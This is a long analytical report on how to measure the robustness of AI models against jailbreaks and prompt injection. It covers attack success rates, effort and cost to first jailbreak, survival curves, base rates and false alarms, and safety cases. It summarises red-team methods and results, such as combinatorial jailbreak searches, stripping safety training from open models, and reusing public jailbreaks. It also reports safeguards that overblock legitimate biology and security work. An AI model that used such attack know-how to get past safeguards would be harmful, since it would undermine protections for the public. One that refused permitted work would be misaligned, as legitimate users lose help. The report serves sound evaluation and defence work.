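Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have ample computing power and can look inside the system, because they wanted to know whether each defence works. They treat measuring how hard it is to break as a separate task. A developer might object that no real attacker has unlimited computing power or that kind of access. But security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system is built, because designs leak and a good defence should survive that. Some defences also withstand attackers with ample computing power. Breaking modern encryption, for example, would take more computing than anyone has, whereas a cluster of ordinary processors can break a weak defence in a day.

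Their own results also weaken the objection. In the search experiments, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Those medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded, but they are far from unlimited. The contestants had no access to the models' internals and did not know which defences they faced. An attacker targeting a public product can also practise on their own account until an injection works and only then send it to the victim, so the victim's provider would see one attempt.

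The objection is partly right. The search attacker could see the filters' confidence scores, and contestants could see the agent's reasoning, which real attackers often can't do. *Claudini* and Zhan and colleagues needed access to the target's internals, so their rates apply directly to open-weight models and much less to models kept on a company's own servers. Some decisions also do concern ordinary attackers. A company that wants to reduce casual misuse can benefit from a filter that experts can beat, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for that. But the company can't cite the filter's 0% on known attacks as evidence of how well it would stop experts.

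### Zeros that follow from the design

Nasr and colleagues left one group of defences out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material. If the plan contains no step that sends an email, nothing hidden in a web page can add one. This design gives decision makers reason to expect a 0% result to hold even against attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the software works as described.

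An agent that has to plan every step in advance is less flexible, because it can't handle a request to read a message and do what the message requires. In the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, the plan rarely depended on the untrusted text. They suggest testing these systems on tasks where it does, because an attacker could then use the text to try to influence the plan.

Developers can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. In October 2025, Meta proposed a "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this the best practical advice available, because he doubts that reliable defences against prompt injection will arrive soon. He also pointed out that an agent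 with only the first and third properties can still do harm. Meta then changed the label on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

### What fixed lists are still good for

If old, public attacks still work against a defence, the developer can conclude that it is weak without running an adaptive test. A low success rate on a static attack set doesn't show that the defence would withstand attackers who adapt. However, results on a static set do give a fair estimate of how the defence would perform against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet and give up when they fail.

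The most recent large test of this sort is the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December. It combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques. Models gain points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, but refusals count for more. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

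The Artificial Analysis test uses common attack techniques, although the company presents it as a simulation of how a motivated person might use each model. Such a person would also try other techniques, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones. For now, a high score is evidence of resistance to familiar attacks. The company tests open-weight models without any separate safety filter and closed models through their developers' own services. This matches what an attacker would meet in each case, but the index therefore compares open-weight models on their own with complete closed products.

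Fixed lists are most useful as regression tests, which software developers run after every change to check that nothing has broken. If a model resisted 500 old attacks last month and 30 of them work after an update, the update has probably weakened a safeguard, and the developer can find out within hours. The comparison works because the list stays the same, but for the same reason the list is a poor guide to new attacks. The comparison also stops working if the attacks end up in the training data, so Gray Swan keeps the items in its benchmarks private. Similarly, if developers patch a reported jailbreak and test the patch only on that jailbreak, they can miss that a slightly different version may still work.

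## What can still be measured when every system can be broken?

If attackers with enough time and skill can break every system, a strong enough test will give every system an attack success rate of 100%. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. The systems differ, but they all get the highest score the test allows. A floor effect also hides the differences, because the attacks are so weak that every system scores 0%.

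Suppose each try against system A has a 10% chance of success and each try against system B has a 0.1% chance. On average, an attacker needs 10 tries per goal against A and 1,000 against B. The best-of-K formula gives the success rate to expect with each attempt budget:

| Tries per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

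With one try at each of 50 goals, B would usually score 0%, and so would a system a hundred times stronger. With 10,000 tries at each goal, A and B would almost certainly both score 100%. The hundredfold difference between them would still appear in the effort to first success, which is the time, queries or money an attacker spends before an attack works.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an automated attack that kept going until it succeeded, reaching a 100% success rate on all 40 models tested. The hardest request took 6 rounds on one model and 926 on another. The median was below ten rounds for 31 of the models, so a tester who stopped after ten rounds would have seen most of the successes but recorded the hardest requests as failures.

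*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes including effort in the score, by giving less credit to attacks that took more steps and none to attacks that failed. This separates A from B, but it combines how often attacks succeed with how many steps they take, which a decision maker may want to know separately. A score of 50% could come from a system that can be broken immediately on half the requests, or from one that can be broken slowly on all of them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing how successful attacks accumulate over repeated tries. In their own tests, changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two jailbreaks, which a single score would have hidden.

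### Attackers who gave up

Effort is awkward to average because some attackers never succeed. If a team stops after 20 hours without a jailbreak, we know only that it would have needed more than 20 hours. Statisticians call such a result censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they deal with it by drawing a survival curve, usually with the Kaplan–Meier formula:

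$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In red teaming, Ŝ(*t*) is the estimated chance that a system is still unbroken after effort *t*. At each time *t*ᵢ when someone succeeded, *d*ᵢ is the number of successes and *n*ᵢ is the number of campaigns still running just before *t*ᵢ.

Suppose ten teams attack the same system separately. Two break it after 2 hours, four run out of money after 5 hours, one breaks it after 10 hours, and the last three stop after 20 hours. The survival curve estimates the chance that a team has not yet broken the system. At 2 hours it drops to 8/10, or 80%. At 10 hours, one of the four teams still working succeeds, so it drops to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. Averaging only the successful times would give 4.7 hours, which is much too low because it leaves out the seven teams that never broke the system. Counting all seven as failures at 10 hours would give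 70%, but four of them had stopped by then, and they might have succeeded if they had continued.

The method assumes that teams stop for reasons unrelated to how close they are to succeeding. If the four teams quit because they saw they were making no progress, the true curve is higher. The curve also ends at 20 hours, and the data don't show whether the next success would have come an hour later or never.

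Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied this approach to AI agents. Their automated attacker made up to ten plans for each harmful task and pursued each plan for up to ten turns. They treated a task as censored if all ten plans failed. To summarise the curve, they add up the share of tasks achieved by each point:

$$\text{RMJD}=\sum_{s=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{first success by plan } s)$$

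Restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD) is 10 if the first plan always works and 1 if only the tenth ever works, although the final attack success rate is 100% in both cases.

In this study, the attacker eventually completed 83% to 87% of the tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-Next and 26% to 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether the prompts named the tools to use. The models ranked in the same order however many plans the attacker tried, so a single budget would have been enough to rank them. Every task had the same limit of ten plans, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is identical to a simple running count. The Kaplan–Meier formula matters more when campaigns stop at different times, as human ones usually do.

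### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, but that the expert time needed varied widely. For two models released six months apart, they found attacks that worked about equally well on requests about biological misuse. Finding the attack took 10 minutes of expert time for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

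Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave two more comparisons:

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Developer, both models recent | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

All six cases ended in a universal jailbreak, so a yes-or-no result would treat them as equal. The second row also shows that a single time to jailbreak for a whole model can mislead, because developers have put most of their effort into defending a few subjects.

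Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric", and each time appears to come from a single campaign. If an attacker is equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, attack times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. The true ratio behind the first row could then be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. Expert work is probably less random, but one campaign per model is still too few to distinguish a 40-fold improvement from a tenfold one.

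The two times also measure different kinds of work. The testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time its inventor spent. For the second model, they had to invent a new attack. Part of the 40-fold increase is therefore the difference between copying an attack and inventing one, although it is real progress if public attacks no longer work. But Davies said that the institute's attackers had improved along with the defences, so the second model might have lasted longer than seven hours against attackers who had not improved.

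More recent jailbreaks took similar amounts of time to develop, though they targeted a different subject. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and could not verify how well OpenAI's final fixes worked. According to the security company Penligent, the institute also found such jailbreaks in every round of tests before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours.

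### What a reliable jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four leading models in June and July 2026. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

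To save money, the testers first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the rest on 24 new requests, then tested those that worked on at least half of these on the full list of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full list in any of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

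| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are what the testers spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. They found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three and divided by three instead of zero, which gives a lower bound on the cost. They describe the result as censored. They observed only that an attacker needs more than 1,500 combinations, and the $14,000 is an estimate based on that, not an amount that anyone spent without success.

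The bound also applies to an average, so a lucky attacker could succeed with much less effort. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to 0.3% of the pool may still work. At that upper limit, a pool of 100 million would contain about 300,000 jailbreaks, and an attacker would have a 3% chance of finding one within ten tries.

The results by domain include a floor effect. The same $14,200 bound applies to the two stronger models in all five domains, and to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than Opus 4.8, or whether either is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

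The zeros in biology for Grok and Gemini may partly come from errors by the automated judge. Human reviewers checked a sample of answers and found that the judge had missed a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been entirely even, because ten jailbreaks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Judge errors are less likely to explain the zeros of the two stronger models, since the reviewers found no real successes in 200 answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

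The models that withstood testing faced a limited set of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The UK institute's experts had broken both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the cyber domain, although OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 with an automated attack that refines its attempts. Those successes were on single requests, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak, but they show the true attack success rate against the model is above zero.

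More than half of those successes (247) came at the first step, and by the third step the number of new successes had fallen sharply. The easy requests had already succeeded, as happens in repeated sampling. The average effort to first success can therefore look small even when the remaining requests would take far more work.

### Which price?

FAR.AI's figures also show how much a cost depends on its definition. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that an attacker could reach Grok 4.5's weakest domain, cyber, for $24. This appears to be the average cost of each jailbreak the testers found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. The technical report therefore has a second estimate:

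$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per candidate}\times\text{candidates per distinct success}$$

Here a candidate is one combination of building blocks. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops the weak ones, and confirms the rest on 103. This way, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain costs $206. If the attacker instead tries every candidate on all 103 requests, it costs $954. The three figures are for the same model, domain and attacks, and the highest is 40 times the lowest.

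The ranking is much more stable than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation, Grok 4.5 stayed the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest throughout. A buyer choosing between models can rely on that order for these attacks. The leaderboard's prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so a government can't use them to tell whether a particular criminal could afford a jailbreak.

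### When 100% is informative

FAR.AI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a lot about the model's safeguards, even though the attacks almost always succeeded. The model refused every direct request. *Security Stress Test* reports that three attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort, then succeeded on 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of requests, respectively. The quickest was a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, which worked on the new model without any changes.

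A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, and a failed attack sets a lower limit. The 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is informative because the upper limit is so low. Anyone who finds the public jailbreak needs about 15 minutes. If a team of experts had reached 100% after a year, we would know only that a year is enough. A score of 0% is more informative when the attackers put in more effort. The model's 0% on direct requests is weak evidence that it is hard to break, because asking takes no effort, but 0% after a year of expert attacks would be strong evidence.

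An upper limit can also be far too high. If the testers had tried only their third attack, they would have reported 150 minutes and been wrong by a factor of ten. Reported effort is always the effort for the easiest method the testers tried, and another attacker may know an easier one.

### Success and the capability gap

When an attack success rate is saturated, evaluators can also measure how much more or less capable the attacker is than the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that these would agree to act as attackers. The attackers used four kinds of jailbreak against 29 targets, with 50 harmful requests and up to 25 tries per request.

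As a measure of capability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

An attacker that scores 73% has a gap of about 1 over a target that scores 50%. For each target, they fitted the line

$$\log\frac{ASR}{1-ASR}=k\delta+b$$

which becomes an S-shaped curve when we plot the ASR itself against the gap. An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), gives *k* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.7 for the median target. These values predict the following results:

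| Capability gap δ | Predicted ASR | Successes expected in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 0 |
| −3 | 0.6% | 0 |
| −1 | 10% | 5 |
| 0 | 33% | 17 |
| 1 | 69% | 35 |
| 3 | 98% | 49 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 50 |

A one-unit change in the gap moves the rate by more than 30 percentage points in the middle of the curve, but by a point or two at most at the ends. If an attacker succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, the curve implies a gap between about 0.1 and 0.9, but if the attacker succeeds on none, the gap could be anything below −1.4.

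This matters because attackers improve. Suppose a new open-weight model raises the attacker's side of the gap by 1.4 units. The success rate climbs to about 33% if the gap was −1.4, but stays close to zero if it was −6. A developer who has measured only 0 successes out of 50 doesn't know which to expect. The developer could find out where the model lies on the curve by testing it with attackers of different strengths, including some that succeed.

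However, the curve is only a rough guide. For gaps below −3.5 it predicts rates under 0.3%, but the earlier version of the paper reports only that observed rates there did not exceed 20%. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores suggested, and the researchers left them out of the general trend. They also found that a better attack method moves the whole curve, so the same gap can mean a higher success rate next year.

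Data from the UK AI Security Institute give even less reason to expect capability to protect a model. In a public competition with human attackers, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. This may be compatible with the findings of Panfilov and colleagues, who compared models across a very wide range of capability and often within one family. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are highly capable, and each cost less than $300 to break.

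Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast treats human ability as fixed, but Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods. The forecast also leaves out people who attack with the help of strong models.

### How stable is a measure of effort?

Any measure of the effort needed to break a system depends partly on who is attacking it. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. Skill therefore raised the rate 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. It also made the two models look more alike, since Grok's rate was 3.5 times Gemini's in the random search but only 1.7 times Gemini's in the expert's.

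Only one expert chose those combinations, and another might have done much better or worse. In Gray Swan's competitions, about three-quarters of the participants never broke a model. The UK institute expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its experts took. Nobody has published a reliable way to convert an expert's hours into a novice's, so a decision maker can't infer from the seven hours how many people could do the same.

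The time needed to break a model also depends on how attackers access it. People who download an open-weight model can easily remove its refusal training and switch off any separate filters, and the institute's experts broke such models very quickly. A time measured through a company's website therefore does not indicate how long the same model would resist attack once its weights are public.

The most abrupt change comes when someone publishes a method. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand people then use it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes this possibility in a risk simulation. As soon as a universal jailbreak becomes public, the simulated attackers start progressing as if the model had no safeguards. A developer who hosts the model can restore some of the lost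 protection by blocking the method.

Automation can have a similar effect without any publication. FAR.AI's toolkit automated a search that used to take a skilled person's time, at a cost of $58, and the agents in *Claudini* designed better attack algorithms largely on their own. A break time measured in 2025 may therefore be out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Testers could check by attacking an old model again whenever their tools improve. If a model that took seven hours to break in 2025 now takes one, a new model that takes seven hours today is stronger than the old one, even though the two reported times are the same.

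## How do base rates change what the number means for harm?

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed. The amount of harm also depends on how many people attack, how long they keep trying and what they can do with the answers.

For a service that handles *N* conversations a day, the expected number of harms a day is

$$H = N \times m \times S_K \times h$$

The share of conversations that are malicious, *m*, is a base rate, meaning how common something is before any test. *S*_K is the probability that an attacker succeeds within K tries, and *h* is the probability that a success leads to harm. Multiplying the number of conversations by *m* and *S*_K gives the expected number of successful attacks.

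Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 100 attackers a day. If each try has a 1% chance of success and each attacker tries once, about one attacker a day will succeed. If each tries 100 times, the best-of-K formula gives each attacker a 63% chance, so about 63 will succeed each day. If one success in 1,000 leads to harm, the attackers who try once cause harm about once in three years, and the persistent ones about once in 16 days, although the one-shot rate is 1% in both cases.

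The example treats each malicious conversation as a separate attacker. If attackers open a new conversation for every try, the same 100 conversations could come from one person with a 63% chance of a single success. A developer who counts malicious conversations without linking them to people could therefore misjudge the number of successful attackers by a factor of 100.

### A harmless 100% and a harmful 0.1%

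The next table uses invented figures for three harmful tasks, and assumes that each harm is equally bad.

| Task | Attempts a year | ASR | Successes that lead to harm | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody attempts it | 1 | 100% | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Common, but the model does it badly | 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Common, and the model does it well | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 10 |

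The third task causes 100 times as much harm as either of the others even though its ASR is a thousandth of theirs, so a developer who ranked the tasks by ASR would fix it last.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks partly accounts for base rates. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. If the first score is zero, the rating is zero, however reliably the jailbreak works. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale does not count attackers, although a jailbreak that is easy to obtain and use will presumably attract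 more of them.

### Attackers respond to the rate

Analysts of terrorism have long used a similar formula. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that it can misdirect spending, partly because its factors are often correlated. Suppose that 99 of 100 attackers are novices who never get past the safeguards and could do nothing with the answers if they did, while one is an expert who always succeeds and always causes harm. The average *S*_K and the average *h* are both 1%, so multiplying the averages predicts 0.01 harms from the 100 attackers, when the true number is one. Calculating the harm separately for each kind of attacker avoids this error.

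Attackers also choose their targets, so *m* can change. A published jailbreak raises the success rate and may also attract people who would not have tried before. Stronger safeguards may send attackers to another company's model, in which case harm from the safeguarded product falls by more than total harm does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may already use different models at different stages of an operation.

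### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Base rates matter just as much to the defender. Suppose the invented service adds a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. Each day it catches 99 of the 100 malicious conversations and flags about 100,000 innocent ones, roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged conversation is malicious:

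$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\times m}{\mathrm{TPR}\times m+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-m)}$$

If a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one in 100,000 conversations is an attack, about 0.1% of the conversations it flags are real attacks. At 10 million conversations a day, raising the true positive rate to 100% would catch one more attack a day. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would spare about 90,000 innocent conversations a day from being flagged, but only about 1% of the flagged conversations would be real attacks.

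In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. The example was a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters far less, since 58% of alarms are still real at the lower false-alarm rate. Axelsson also cited studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

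A low base rate also makes some reassuring statistics uninformative. On the hypothetical service, 99.999% of conversations are harmless before anyone installs a filter. A developer who reports that 99.999% of the conversations the filter let through were harmless has given no evidence that the filter works.

Real filters have false alarm rates much lower than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. On 10 million conversations, that would be 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. Even if all 100 attackers were among the 5,000, they would account for only 2% of the flags, and few of them would be asking about such weapons. In one version, a classifier that uses little compute screened all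 traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute instead of causing a refusal.

A developer can also look at accounts instead of single conversations. An attacker who has 100 malicious conversations will set off the 99% filter about 99 times, while an innocent user with 100 conversations will set it off about once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* likewise proposes policies that wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. The weakness is that false alarms cluster on particular people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter's predecessor blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry questions. A chemist who asked 100 of them could expect three or four blocks, and might look more like an attacker than an ordinary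 user.

### The price of a lower rate

A developer can push the ASR towards 0% by making the safeguards quicker to trigger, but they will then also trigger for more innocent users. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, a less capable model answers instead. If 4% of 10 million daily sessions triggered them, 400,000 sessions a day would get the weaker model, and at most 100 of those would belong to the attackers in the example.

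Many of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it believes they are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only requests in that margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only these requests can still raise the attack success rate.

The 5% is an average, and the burden falls mostly on people in a few fields. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. An August update reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about topics such as symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark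 Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Security specialists had similar trouble. SC Media quoted an IBM researcher who said the model refused even to read a blog post that touched on security.

Reported false alarm rates need a definition too. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* reports a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives for the newer model, while Anthropic says it widened the safety margin. Both can be true, because the company defines a false positive as a block it did not intend. Users with a legitimate request lose the better answer whether or not the block was intended.

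Blocking every flagged conversation on the hypothetical service is worthwhile only if stopping one attack does more good than wrongly blocking about 1,000 harmless conversations does harm. Blocking would not be justified to prevent rude poems, but it probably would be to prevent a pandemic. Sending flagged users to a weaker model instead of refusing them is easier to justify, because each mistake does less harm.

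### How often do real attackers try?

These calculations all depend on *m*, and the published evidence on it is poor. Developers mostly report the misuse they caught, without the totals needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The company did not give the number of users alongside these figures or the reasons for the bans, which can include using Claude from an unsupported country. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection. In the second half, users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700, which is 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither percentage measures how many bans were mistakes, because most banned users did not appeal.

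More detailed reports cover fewer cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the company described these as a subset with enough detail to study, so the total number banned is at least 832. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which the company warns are not typical misuse. Only one involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months. Attackers may have tried it and failed, used it without being noticed, or managed well enough with older Claude models, which some of them used to run large hacking campaigns.

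OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds further case studies. A network can include many accounts, so these counts do not give *m* either. In the 2025 report, OpenAI's models refused plainly malicious requests, but attackers mostly asked for things that looked innocent, such as translations or pieces of code, and probably put them to harmful use elsewhere. The usual tests would miss this, because such a model could score 0% on a list of openly harmful requests and still help attackers every day. OpenAI found no evidence that this help gave the attackers new abilities, although it may have saved them time.

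The same report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. If so, at least a quarter of these scam-related uses are malicious, a far higher share than we would expect across all conversations. At a base rate of 25%, about 97% of the flags from the filter with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would be correct. A filter that is nearly useless on general traffic can therefore work very well on a narrow subject where misuse is more common.

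Researchers can search public web pages for prompt injections. Google did this in 2026 and ran into the same problem as Axelsson. Most early detections were false alarms, often articles explaining prompt injection to researchers. SecurityWeek reports that after Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these, the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, instructions to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks. Even a correct count of malicious pages would not give *m*, because agents visit some pages far more often than others.

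The example's rate of one in 100,000 is therefore only an assumption. At one in a million, the persistent attackers would succeed about 6 times a day, and at one in 1,000, about 6,300 times a day. The difference between an ASR of 1% and one of 2% is small compared with this range.

### When one success would be too many

Averages may be the wrong tool for judging catastrophes. Suppose one system leads to 1,000 frauds a year that cost $1,000 each, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 million a year in both cases, even though a society can compensate fraud victims but might never recover from the disaster. A red team also can't come close to verifying a one-in-a-million chance. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, but the test results would probably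 look the same.

Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it blocked nearly all biology questions. It expected many false alarms but judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. People who work on such programmes would be a tiny share of a model's users, but if even one conversation in 10 million came from them, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have one such conversation every day.

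Worst-case reasoning can also fail by ignoring how likely the worst case is, which critics call probability neglect. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that US officials fixated on worst cases after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It estimates that the extra security spending would have been cost-effective only if it had stopped 1,667 otherwise successful attacks every year. A developer who considered only the worst case could justify blocking biology questions permanently, whatever the loss to medicine.

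The criticism is weaker for AI-assisted weapons than for terrorism, because there is no comparable record of past attacks for estimating the probability. It is still a good reason to ask a developer for a range of probabilities, however wide, and for the burden the safeguards place on innocent users, because knowing that a disaster is possible is not enough to decide how much to block.

The right measure therefore depends on the harm. For fraud and other frequent harms, the most useful figure is the average success rate over realistic attempts, weighted by how often people make them. For catastrophic harms, the most useful figure is the least effort any attacker in the threat model needs to succeed, reported separately for each subject. Averaging across subjects can hide a catastrophic risk, because a model that scores 0% in nine subjects and 100% on biological weapons averages only 10%.

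A project to cause a catastrophe usually needs many answers, so how many questions a jailbreak works on can matter more than whether it works once. If a project needs answers to 20 questions and a jailbreak permanently fails on a random half of all such questions, the chance that it works on all 20 is about one in a million. If it works on 99% of them, the chance is 82%. An attacker may be able to fill some gaps from other sources, which would raise the first figure much more than the second.

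## How do developers turn red-team results into a safety case?

To decide whether to release a model, developers need to know more than how much effort a jailbreak takes. Some now make their argument for release in a safety case, a kind of document engineers have long written for nuclear plants and railways. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind adopts this definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

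A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are doubts that would break the connection if they proved right. Suppose a developer claims that novices can't use its model to build a certain weapon. The evidence is that 20 experts worked for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The argument is that novices have less skill than the experts and would need answers to dozens of questions. One defeater is that novices might copy a jailbreak that someone else publishes. Another is that the experts may have attacked a different version of the safeguards. If either doubt proved right, the red-team result would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim.

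Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. An attack success rate of 100% doesn't weaken this case, because a jailbreak can't extract an ability the model lacks. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards, and red-team results become central evidence.

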